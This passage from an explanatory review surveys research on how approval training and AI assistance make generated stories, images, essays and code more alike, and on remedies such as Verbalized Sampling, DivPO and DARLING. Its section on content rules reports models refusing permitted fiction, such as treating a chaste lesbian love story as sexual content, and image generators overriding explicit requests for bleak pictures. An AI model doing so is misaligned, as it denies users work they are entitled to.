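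Other generators were less prone to this problem. Tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore's ratings didn't significantly reduce how often it followed such captions. Flux Krea, whose developers tuned it to their own taste rather than to a general standard, followed them better than any other Flux model, though it also started from a less processed version of Flux. Google's Nano Banana could produce both attractive and deliberately unattractive pictures. So training for approval can make a generator override an explicit request for something ugly or bleak, but developers can avoid this.

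### How a small lead crowds out the rest

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain how training can stop a model from producing even an ordinary picture if it scores slightly lower than another. They studied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model makes several images for the same caption. A reward model scores each image separately, and training makes images that score above the group's average more likely.

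Suppose a model asked for an elephant draws it from the front 60% of the time, scoring 8, and from the side 40% of the time, scoring 7.5. The average is 7.8, so training makes the above-average front view more common and the side view rarer. When front views reach 90%, the average is 7.95, and the side view is now 0.45 below it instead of 0.3. The gap keeps growing as side views become rarer, and nothing in the scores pushes the model back towards them. The same arithmetic applies to faces, poses and camera angles. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of these methods, calls the result "preference mode collapse".

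A KL penalty would limit this, but Liu and colleagues left it out of the standard method they compared against because it slowed the improvement in quality. Their examples of collapse may therefore be more extreme than a cautious developer would see. They also argue that the usual penalty is weakest when it is most needed. Many image generators start with random noise and refine it in steps. The first third of these steps, when the model settles the layout, accounts for about two-thirds of the change in variety, but the standard formula penalises changes to these steps the least.

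The researchers tested their explanation by adding a bonus for rare kinds of image and strengthening the penalty on the early steps. Variety was 13–18% higher than with the standard method at similar quality. In one run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the bonus kept the model producing such views for the rest of training. Scoring images one at a time therefore seems to be a cause of the sameness, though these experiments can't show how much variety commercial generators have lost this way.

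### A loop without raters

Pictures can also become generic without any new training. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, to LLaVA, a model that describes pictures. The generator drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described it, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. The researchers ran this loop for 100 rounds with each of 100 prompts, chosen to be as different as possible, at seven levels of randomness, making 700 runs in total.

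One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military operation. Later images showed people reading in a library, then the library's architecture, and finally a luxurious red room. Across all the runs, the final images fell into 12 groups, including gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and stormy lighthouses.

Nobody rated these pictures, and neither model changed during the experiment. Each description probably left out some unusual details, and the generator filled the gaps with whatever was typical. People do something similar. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, which Hintze and colleagues cite, stories passed from person to person drifted towards what the tellers expected. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributed the models' drift largely to a bias in the training images, whose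 common denominator is "what we take pictures of".

The two models' earlier training could still have included some optimisation for approval. But in a test of four image generators, including one designed for aesthetic appeal, the choice of generator explained only 0.2% of the variation in how much the content changed from one round to the next. The choice of model used to describe the images explained 13.6%. If aesthetic tuning were causing the drift, the choice of generator should have mattered more.

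The figure of 12 groups is approximate. One group covers domestic scenes and food, and another covers landscapes and animals, so pictures in the same group can differ a good deal. The researchers found more groups when they analysed each level of randomness separately. Few people would pass a picture back and forth 100 times, but most of the drift happened early, and the size of the changes settled after about 20 rounds. A much shorter automated process could therefore lose a lot of what was unusual in the original request.

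### Content rules

A model may also refuse to write something because the developer's rules forbid it. If a company bans graphic violence, its chatbot may refuse to write a murder scene that readers would love, and hiring raters with more adventurous taste wouldn't change that. Some refusals misapply the rules, as when a model treats a chaste love story between two women as sexual content. None of the studies of stories and pictures above measured how often models refuse to write violent, sexual or queer-themed fiction.

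Rules and taste are hard to separate because both can affect the same ratings. A rater who follows written guidelines may reject a bloody scene that he would have enjoyed as a reader. The reward model is trained on the rejection but not the reason for it, so it may learn to mark down grim scenes that the guidelines allow. Guo and colleagues found a similar confusion in image safety research, where some datasets label pictures as "violence" or "self-harm" merely because they show negative emotions. A company that filters pictures with such labels would block sad ones along with dangerous ones.

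Users can easily notice a refusal. Someone who asks for a bleak ending and is refused can object or try another model. If the model writes a hopeful ending instead, the user may assume that it misunderstood or decide that the hopeful version is good enough.

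## Has the sameness reached what people write and publish?

A writer can delete a chatbot's hopeful ending and write a bleak one, so a model's sameness may not survive in the finished work. Many experiments have tested how much of it survives by giving a model to some writers and not to others. One of the earliest also compared a base model with a tuned one, which makes it the most relevant to the effects of training.

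### Essays written with a base model and a tuned one

For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce short opinion essays on questions such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Padmakumar and He collected 300 essays, ten on each of ten topics in each condition.

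When writers pressed the tab key, the model offered five ways to continue the text, which they could accept, edit or ignore. They used both models about equally. With either one, they accepted a suggestion around 70% of the time, and the model wrote about a third of the finished text. The researchers then had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points.

| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 (base) | With InstructGPT (tuned) |
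|---|---|---|---|
| Average overlap between essays' key points, from 0 to 1 | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Distinct key points, as a share of all key points | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Distinct five-word phrases, as a share of all such phrases | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.7% |

Only the essays written with InstructGPT were significantly less varied than those written alone, and also less varied, again significantly, than those written with GPT-3. The figures in the second row depend on how similar two points must be to count as one, but the InstructGPT essays were the least varied at every threshold the researchers tried.

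The loss came from the text InstructGPT contributed. Its five suggestions overlapped with one another nearly twice as much as GPT-3's did, while the passages people typed themselves were about as varied with either model. InstructGPT's suggestions don't seem to have made the essays much better, since ratings of ten essays from each condition showed no clear difference in quality, although ten is a very small sample.

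Essays written with InstructGPT overlapped only about 8% more than those written alone. The main significance tests treat each essay's score as independent, even though every score depends on the other essays, so they overstate the certainty of the result. But a test that reshuffled essays between the groups also found a significant loss of distinct key points.

The experiment can't show that preference tuning was responsible, because InstructGPT had also undergone supervised fine-tuning, which in most open pipelines removes more variety than preference tuning does. It does show that post-training can affect what people write, at least when they accept a model's sentences one at a time.

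*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes this as one of the first demonstrations that writing with a language model makes content more alike. But the best-known later experiments, including the one with Indian and American writers, gave people only finished chatbots, so the evidence comparing chatbots with base models still consists largely of 300 essays from 2023.

### Better stories that resemble one another

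The most influential experiment on stories is Doshi and Hauser's *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024). They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one short story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered AI ideas.

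Stories by writers who could request five ideas from GPT-4 scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than stories by unaided writers. Writers who had done poorly on a creativity test gained the most. But access to the ideas also made the stories more alike, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories. GPT-4 supplied only ideas, so a model can make stories more alike without co-writing them line by line.

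de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the overall effect at 0.334 standard deviations, which is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random work made with AI would resemble the rest of its group more than a random work made without AI does about 59% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

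The effect was strongest when people came up with ideas for a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in more open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports no strong evidence of differences among open-ended exercises, writing and visual art. A few studies suggest that people's ideas stay more alike in later tasks without AI, but there are too few to be confident.

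Studies that find an effect are easier to publish than studies that find none, which could inflate the average effect. De Rooij and Biskjaer report that publication bias doesn't explain their result, but statistical checks for it can miss a lot when there are only 19 studies.

The pooled result is good evidence that AI help makes people's work somewhat more alike on the kinds of tasks researchers set. It doesn't separate the effect of tuning from the effect of using any language model.

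### Before and after ChatGPT

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves whether to use AI and how much of its text to keep. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for changes in 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles from Patch and 80,238 computer-science abstracts. The texts date from 2018 to late 2024, except for the news articles, which end in late 2023. For each month, the researchers measured how much the texts varied in complexity and used detection software to estimate how many were written by AI.

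| Texts | Variation before ChatGPT | At its launch | Afterwards | Did AI use predict the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-science abstracts | Already falling | No clear change | Fell faster | Yes |
| Reddit stories | Roughly flat | No clear change | Fell | Yes |
| Patch news | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Fell, with borderline significance | No |

The only sudden drop was in Patch's news, where AI use did not predict the change. That drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because it coincided with the launch, before many local reporters could have adopted the tool. The slower declines on Reddit and in the abstracts fit gradual adoption better.

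Even there, the evidence is limited. "Predict" means that the amount of AI text in earlier months improved a forecast of variation in later ones. A third factor, such as a change in who was posting, could affect both. The Reddit test also looked back 20 months in a series of only 83, which leaves little data to test the relationship. Most importantly, the study has no comparison group of similar writers without access to AI.

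The paper's headline figure, a 21–50% fall in variation, comes from a separate experiment. Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Variation usually fell, but it rose by about 23% when Llama corrected the abstracts' grammar, though that rise narrowly missed statistical significance. The headline figure therefore describes what could happen if everyone had one of these older models rewrite their whole text and kept the result. Many people don't do that, so published writing has presumably changed less.

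Rewriting also hid some of what a text reveals about its author. When software predicted authors' traits from their writing, its accuracy score was about six points out of 100 lower after the rewrite. Its predictions also shifted towards older, male and Democratic authors. This changes how people sound, but not necessarily what they argue.

### Did the meaning survive?

Sourati and colleagues concluded that the rewrites largely kept the original content, because 87% had an embedding similarity to the original above 0.95. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that rewriting is so harmless. The study used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with experts' comments and the students' own revisions. Three newer models revised the same drafts using the same comments.

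The models changed the essays more than the students did and pushed them in a similar direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. The students' small changes took their essays in different directions. In one draft, a student argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, reversed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". The two versions share a subject and many words, so their embeddings could easily be very similar.

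Abdulhai and colleagues also had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave a random 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were 69% more likely to take a neutral position than essays by people without access, and they were similar to one another in meaning. Essays by people who used the model mostly for information or advice were about as varied as the unaided ones.

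The study used random assignment, but people decided for themselves how much to rely on the model, so the difference between heavy and light users is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison would be. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more likely both to let a chatbot write the essay and to end up neutral.

### Same code, different solutions

Wording and ideas are easier to separate in computer code, because two programs can use the same variable names but solve a problem differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site.

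The clearest change is in random seeds, numbers that programmers set so that a program makes the same "random" choices each time it runs. Programmers generally treat the choice of seed as unimportant, and many already used 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among submissions with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% around ChatGPT's release to 92% by May 2026.

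Burtch then measured the programs' similarity in two ways, by comparing their literal text and by using an embedding model designed to capture what code does. After ChatGPT's release, the text of programs in the same contest became more alike, but the similarity of their approaches didn't change significantly. The pattern also held among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of AI-dependent beginners doesn't explain it.

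The finding about approach is less certain than the one about text. On one measure, the average distance between programs, the margin of error for approach is wide enough to include a decline as steep as the one for text. The difference is clearer on a second measure, which estimates how many independent ways the programs differ. That number fell for text and, if anything, rose for approach. But in contests with more AI-written comments, programs were also somewhat more alike in approach, though the effect was about half as large as for text.

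Burtch's explanation is that people keep control of the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model. Variable names and the code for loading data and drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine-learning algorithm did not. A contestant might specify the algorithm but never mention the seed. The same could happen with fiction. Someone who asks for a story about a cannery strike will get one, but the model may name the foreman Elias and end with everyone reconciling.

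Kaggle contestants also have a strong reason to look for an approach others have missed, because the site ranks them by results. People writing a birthday poem or a cover letter may leave more of the substance to the model.

*LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends* examined the essays of 372,793 applicants to four US universities and found the opposite pattern to Burtch's. After ChatGPT's release, the essays' vocabulary became more varied while their ideas became more alike. Burtch's explanation could account for both results if programmers usually choose their own method but applicants ask a chatbot what to write about, though this is only a possibility. The study also compares applicants from different years, so it is again hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

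### When longer texts look more alike

Many studies of homogenisation rely on text embeddings, which can make a change in length look like a change in meaning. Fengming Liu reported that conservatives' comments on one Reddit forum became more alike after ChatGPT's launch, while liberals' comments on a similar forum changed much less. Liu and Shu later reanalysed those forums in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) and concluded that the difference came mostly from comment length.

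The usual measure of similarity between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. It is 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In DeBERTa, the model Liu had used, nearly all embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so even two random comments score 0.92. Longer comments tend to lie closer to this shared direction than short ones.

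If every comment has a cosine of *a* with the shared direction, and the comments have nothing else in common, any two of them will have a similarity of about *a*². Raising *a* from 0.95 to 0.98 therefore increases their similarity from 0.90 to 0.96, even if one comment is about taxes and the other is about dogs.

To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. The comments' average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150 words, an increase eight times as large as the change Liu had originally reported. They then replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, regardless of its author, subject or date. This "placebo" reproduced 81% of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals.

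Comment length also explains the timing. The conservatives' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Their measured similarity fell with their length and then levelled off. The original analysis assumed that the fall would otherwise have continued, so it counted the levelling-off as a rise.

On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, answers became longer instead. Two technical sites seemed to become more homogeneous after ChatGPT's launch, but the placebo reproduced the whole increase. After correcting for length, Liu and Shu found no homogenisation following the launch, either on the technical sites or within either political camp on Reddit. The two camps did become more alike, but this happened between 2019 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

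News can also make writing more alike, and researchers who compare a quiet year with an election year could mistake this for an effect of AI. Comments from different Reddit discussions became more alike in the week of a major political event and the week after, then returned to normal by the sixth week. People were discussing the same subject, but comments within the same discussion were no more alike than usual.

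Liu and Shu searched for other studies that use embeddings to measure homogenisation and judged ten of the 31 they found to be at medium or high risk of such errors. Six of the ten compare texts over time. One is Corpus and colleagues' 2025 study of online petitions, and another is Patel and colleagues' comparison of 68 models. Their results may still be right. The petitions may well have become more alike, but a change in their length could produce the same pattern. Someone would need to run the placebo on them to find out.

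Experiments that randomly assign people to use AI provide safer evidence, though AI can still affect how much they write. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, the stories written with AI ideas were 10–17% longer. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories with three embedding models, and those written with AI ideas were still more alike in all of them. With DeBERTa, adjusting for length reduced the effect to 0.21 standard deviations, just short of conventional statistical significance. Length probably doesn't explain Padmakumar and He's result, because the essays written with InstructGPT were slightly shorter than the others and also more alike in a direct comparison of wording.

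Researchers often correct embeddings by subtracting the average from each text's embedding and then scaling what remains to a standard length, but this can create a new error. When Liu and Shu did this to Doshi and Hauser's stories, the AI-assisted ones appeared *less* alike than the unaided ones. The AI-assisted stories were close to the average, so subtracting it left very little, and scaling up the remainder magnified minor differences. Of the 12 comparisons over time that Liu and Shu list, only Burtch's study subtracts the average. If it also rescaled the remainders, it could have missed some real convergence in approach.

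This critique weakens Sourati and colleagues' claim about content, because a similarity of 0.95 means little unless we know how similar two unrelated texts would be. It doesn't directly affect their main result, which is about variation in writing complexity.

### More works and fewer ideas

AI-assisted works could add to the range available to readers even if they are more alike. Suppose a shop sells 100 novels with 50 different plots, two novels for each. AI then helps people publish another 900 novels, which use only 20 plots, ten of them new. The shop now has 60 plots instead of 50, but the chance that two random novels share a plot has risen from 1% to about 4%. A study of average similarity would report homogenisation even though a reader willing to search would have more plots to choose from.

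Burtch cites research by Zhou, Lee and Gu, which found that image generators narrowed some aspects of the work people posted on a large digital art platform and widened others. Burtch also cites Gartenberg and colleagues, who argue that pressure to publish may lead academic researchers to use AI to write more papers, with worse writing and a narrower range of topics.

AI can also affect which work gets published. Abdulhai and colleagues report that detection software classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference, as AI-generated, even though the conference prohibits them. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers that had one review from a person and one from a model. The AI reviews gave scores about one point higher and put less weight on clarity and significance and more on criteria like reproducibility and scalability.

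Like a publisher's editors, reviewers help decide what gets published, so a shared set of AI preferences could narrow the range of papers accepted. But Abdulhai and colleagues did not test whether the accepted papers became more alike, and human reviewers still wrote or co-wrote most of the reviews.

None of this shows how much AI-made work people read, watch or listen to. The studies of Reddit stories, news articles and code count a text with no readers the same as one with a million. That difference can matter a lot. In Hollywood, the range of films made stayed broad while ticket sales shifted heavily towards franchises. For books and music, researchers would need to know which titles had AI help and how many people bought or played each one. A large number of similar AI novels that nobody opens would change a shop's catalogue but have little effect on what people read, unless they made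 other books harder to find.

### Paying people to be different

Participants in an experiment have little reason to care whether their story resembles someone else's, which may lead researchers to overestimate the effect of AI. Jo and Raghavan (2026) tested this in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* by offering some people bonuses for originality and others bonuses for technical quality. In the first experiment, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half the participants in each experiment had to use GPT-5 mini at least once, but could otherwise use it however they liked.

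Most people with access to the model asked it for a complete draft. The drafts were very similar, and many of the stories began with "I woke up", but people usually changed them a lot. Measured by embeddings, the model's first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the final versions. Testing chatbots alone would therefore greatly overstate how alike the finished works are.

Editing removed only part of the effect. Across both experiments, AI-assisted work was significantly more alike than unaided work in 19 of 28 comparisons using embeddings. In the story experiment, people restored most of the variety in wording, but the stories were still more alike in style and narrative, as measured by embeddings.

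In the larger experiment, AI users who could earn a bonus for originality wrote significantly more varied camera pitches than AI users paid for quality, on six of seven embedding measures. The stories showed a similar pattern, but it wasn't statistically significant. Even with the bonus, AI users' pitches and stories were not as varied as those of people writing alone.

The people paid for originality still used the chatbot but kept less of its text. In the pitch experiment, typically 67% of their phrases came from the model, compared with 87% for those paid for quality. Story writers in the originality group spent up to 50% more time on their prompts without a matching gain in variety, so Jo and Raghavan think that most of the improvement came from people's own editing. Paying for originality modestly lowered technical quality.

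The two payment schemes differed in how competitive they were, as well as in what they rewarded. Only the most original quarter of participants could win an originality bonus, whereas anyone whose work was good enough could earn the quality bonus. Competition alone may have made people try harder to be different. Many creative markets are also competitive, though, and a novelist who wants to stand out has a stronger incentive than a small bonus.

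Some people also avoid using the model without being paid to. In Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment, 12 of the 55 people with access to GPT-4o mini refused to let it write any of their essay. Those who relied on it heavily said the result was less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with it as people who wrote alone. If readers come to recognise and dislike a chatbot's style, more writers may avoid it, but these experiments lasted less than an hour, too short to show whether that is happening.

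In Jo and Raghavan's experiments, people who kept more of the model's text reported more experience with AI tools. They may have just liked or trusted the tools more, so this doesn't show that practice makes anyone's writing less distinctive. But it gives little reason to expect the sameness to disappear as people get used to chatbots.

### Approval training or a shared model?

Many people can use the same model without their work becoming more alike, if the model's answers vary enough. If it suggests each of ten plots equally often, two writers will get the same one 10% of the time. If it suggests one plot 70% of the time and the other nine equally often, they will match about 50% of the time. A shared model makes work more alike when its answers vary less than its users' own ideas would have. Training for approval is one possible cause of this lack of variety.

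Padmakumar and He's experiment is the only one of these studies that bears directly on the cause, because its participants wrote with both a base model and a tuned one. The experiments by Doshi and Hauser and by Jo and Raghavan compared people with and without a finished chatbot. Their results, and those of the studies of Reddit, news articles and college essays, would probably have been much the same if the chatbots' narrowness had come entirely from their training text or from imitating other models.

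Raters' approval may have played no role in the spread of the number 42. It was already a favourite in programmers' code, so models could have learned the habit there and spread it further.

How people use a model also matters. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), people who wrote essays with one AI assistant had more similar ideas than people who wrote alone, but people who worked with two assistants in different roles did not. This suggests that changing how an assistant works with people can reduce the sameness, though the result needs repeating because only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable essays.

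The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo's checkpoints, so Padmakumar and He's experiment could now be repeated with a much cleaner comparison. One group of writers would use the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning, and another would use the same model after preference tuning. If the second group's essays were more alike, training for approval would be the likely cause.

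## Can training and prompting restore variety?

A writer who finds a chatbot's stories too alike can't retrain it, but can change the request. With Verbalized Sampling, a prompting method that Zhang and colleagues derived from their theory of typicality bias, the writer asks for several answers at once, each with its probability. Their ready-made prompt is an instruction to give five responses to every query, sampled at random either from all possible responses or only from those with probabilities below 0.10. The user then types an ordinary request, such as one for a short story about a bear.

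A tuned model tends to give the most typical response to any request, so when asked for a joke about coffee, it tends to give one particular joke. If the prompt instead asks for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a range of jokes, which Zhang and colleagues argue resembles the range the model learned from its original training text. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states this way, its stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of such text, whereas ordinary requests kept producing a few states, such as California and Texas.

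Researchers tested Verbalized Sampling on poems, stories and jokes, collecting 30 answers to each of 100 prompts per task. Variety, measured by embeddings, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with ordinary requests. When asked in the ordinary way for stories opening "Without a goodbye," one model wrote three in which a woman named Elara vanishes and leaves her side of the bed cold. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote one story about a friend who emails to say he is moving to Patagonia, another about the last star going out, and a third about a DJ who collapses behind his turntables.

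People noticed the difference too. Raters compared pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | Ordinary request | Request for five answers | Request for five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, simply asking for five gave nearly all of the improvement. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

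The basic version of the prompt lowered quality, according to an AI judge, though less in larger models. Asking the model to think first, or to produce further batches in later turns, avoided the loss and improved quality in larger models. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Anyone can use the method, including with commercial chatbots, but someone who wants one story has to generate five.

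These results don't show how much variety would reach a large group of users. The 30 answers came from six requests for five answers each. If all six lists had contained the same five plots, 83% of the pairs of answers would still have had different plots, yet a thousand users would share five plots among them. Users also choose from the list, and if most pick the story about the daughter who relights the lighthouse, the results narrow again. Software could pick one of the five at random, but some users would then get a story they like less.

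### Is the variety still in the model?

Zhang and colleagues also tried Verbalized Sampling on the checkpoints of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model's poems scored 45.4% for variety. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after preference training with DPO. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed at around 30% throughout post-training. After DPO, the model kept 66.8% of the base model's variety with Verbalized Sampling and 23.8% with ordinary requests. The prompt therefore prevented almost all of the loss during DPO, but about a third of the base model's variety had already been lost by the end of fine-tuning.

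Karouzos and colleagues seem to contradict this when they conclude that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning after training has finished, but they never asked a model for varied answers. Their only change after training was to switch off reasoning in the Think versions of Olmo 3 by starting each response with an empty reasoning section. This hardly changed variety on most tasks, and it lowered accuracy by 8% to 32% on six tasks with checkable answers.

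Even that narrower result has exceptions in the study's data. Without reasoning, the average distance between the finished model's summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. For summaries of news articles, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with 0.279 for the base model. Some of the added variety was probably worse writing, since an AI judge's ratings of the news summaries dropped sharply.

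The Olmo experiment is good evidence that reasoning isn't the main cause of repetition in those models. It doesn't rule out that a better prompt could help, and the Tülu result suggests that one can. But the two experiments used models of very different sizes, and neither restored all the variety that training had removed.

### Why a higher temperature garbles text

Many programs also let users raise a model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks unlikely words. A temperature of *t* raises each possible next word's probability to the power 1/*t*, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

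Suppose one sensible next word has a probability of 99.9%, and 1,000 nonsensical ones share the remaining 0.1% equally. At a temperature of 1.4, the nonsensical words' share rises to about 5%. A 100-word story would then almost certainly contain at least one of them, and the model would have to continue from the mistake. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained with DPO and run at 1.4 writes a story about a doctor who takes "her sibling's warm hand", but the text soon breaks down into fragments of computer code.

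A higher temperature may also do little to vary the plot. In the earlier example, training had reduced the logbook plot to one story in 5,000. Even if a single word decided between the two plots, a temperature of 1.4 would raise that share only to about one in 440. Smaller increases in temperature can still be useful, and Zhang and colleagues got a better balance of variety and quality by combining temperature with their prompt.

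### Changing what training rewards

Slocum and colleagues' own remedy, Soft Preference Learning, changes the KL penalty. The usual penalty discourages answers that the starting model would rarely give, and it also encourages the model to spread its probability over many answers. A single number, β, sets the strength of both effects. Soft Preference Learning keeps β for closeness to the starting model and adds a separate weight, α, for the spread. For two answers, the formula becomes:

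*final odds = (starting odds)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)*

When α equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. When α is 1 and both answers start out equally likely, a 70/30 split among raters produces a 70/30 split in the model's answers. Raising α above β also weakens the starting model's bias towards certain answers, which raising β alone would not do.

Slocum and colleagues tested Soft Preference Learning on Mistral 7B. When asked for stories about a doctor and a relative, the version trained with DPO kept calling the doctor Amelia. Soft Preference Learning gave more varied names and family relationships, with far fewer garbled words than a high temperature produced. It worked best at intermediate values of α. Quality declined at high values, possibly because the model was then reproducing raters' mistakes as well as their preferences.

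Another option keeps the usual formula but changes which answers the model learns to prefer. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write many answers to each request and scored them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would typically train the model to prefer the best answer to the worst. Their method, DivPO, trains it to prefer the most unusual answer in the high-scoring group to the most common answer in the low-scoring group. If the logbook scored a little below the rescue but still made the high-scoring group, its rarity would make it the preferred answer.

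When Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, it named more than a tenth of them Astrid. DivPO made the invented names, birthplaces and jobs up to 45.6% more varied than DPO did. It also increased the variety of stories by 74.6% while winning about as many quality comparisons as standard methods. However, one of the story tasks required only five keywords to go with a title.

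A third method, DARLING, rewards difference during reinforcement learning. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, trained a classifier on human judgements to decide whether two answers mean essentially the same thing. DARLING multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so a quality score of 0.9 becomes 0.6. An original joke that scores 0.7 keeps its full score and now ranks higher than either of them.

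The table shows the results of further training for Llama 3.1 8B, with AI judges deciding the win rates.

| Further training | Distinct answers per request | Win rate, general requests | Win rate, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 32% | 7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 49% | 61% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 44% | 54% |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55% | 69% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning removed about three-fifths of the model's variety, while DARLING removed none and improved quality more. Li and colleagues think that producing more kinds of answer during training also leads a model to better ones. In a larger Llama model, DARLING raised the number of distinct answers from 2.95 to 4.26. When asked four times where to shop for a leather wallet, that model gave Amazon every time before DARLING, and Fossil, Coach and Bellroy (twice) afterwards.

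This is the best evidence that variety can be increased without reducing quality. But both Llama models had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't show that DARLING can recover all the variety lost since the base model. DivPO's lower win rates don't necessarily contradict the earlier study, which compared DivPO with DPO, not with this kind of reinforcement learning.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose a more drastic change, MARA, which aims to make every good answer equally likely. It raises the rewards of good answers that the starting model rarely gives, just enough to cancel their disadvantage. Suppose two answers both earn a reward of 1, but one is nine times as likely as the other under the starting model. With β at 0.1, MARA adds 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22, to the rarer answer's reward, and the two become equally likely. The researchers report more variety with no loss of quality,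 in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

Sinha and colleagues instead divide each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer. This cancels the advantage that common answers get from coming up more often in training. Without a KL penalty, the model then gives answers in proportion to their rewards, so an answer with twice the reward appears twice as often.

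DivPO, DARLING and MARA all still need some measure of quality. They can protect unusual work only if it already scores well, so they can't correct a reward model that marks such work down. If the reward model were HPSv3, for example, they would do little for a picture like *The Scream*, which HPSv3 scores far below polished AI images.

Only someone who trains a model can use these methods. Researchers at Meta developed DivPO and DARLING, so at least one large developer has studied the problem closely. Their papers report experiments on Llama models but don't establish that any company uses the methods in a commercial chatbot. It should be easiest to persuade a product team to adopt DARLING, since it also raised the win rates that companies compete on.

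### Training on the writing one wants to match

Supervised fine-tuning removes much of the variety in open models, but it doesn't have to. Skobelev and colleagues proved that a model that closely matches its target must have nearly the same amount of variety. The chance that two of the model's answers match differs from the chance that two people's answers match by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the two distributions of answers. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. This is consistent with their survey results, in which models approached human variety as they were given more human answers.

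A novelist's publisher or a small developer could do this with an open model and a suitable collection of texts. But the method copies the collection's faults as well as its variety, so a collection with few Nigerian writers would produce a model with the same gap. Skobelev and colleagues tested surveys and computer programs, so we don't know how many examples fiction would need. Readers in the earlier experiment liked GPT-4o's imitations of acclaimed authors, which suggests that training on human writing can produce good prose, but each of those models imitated a single author.

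Developers who train models on examples written by other models can at least make those examples more varied. Karouzos and colleagues advise using several teacher models with different training, though they expect this to slow the loss of variety more than prevent it. Zhang and colleagues used Verbalized Sampling to write 1,000 mathematics questions, then trained small models on them. With the best version of the prompt, those models averaged 37.5% on three mathematics tests, compared with 30.6% when the questions came from ordinary prompts and 32.8% with no such training. Varied examples might also help a model learn to write fiction, but this experiment didn't test that.

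### Giving outvoted raters a share

More variety won't necessarily help groups with minority preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposes training a separate reward model for each group of raters, then tuning the language model to maximise the score of whichever group it serves worst. The tuning still includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point.

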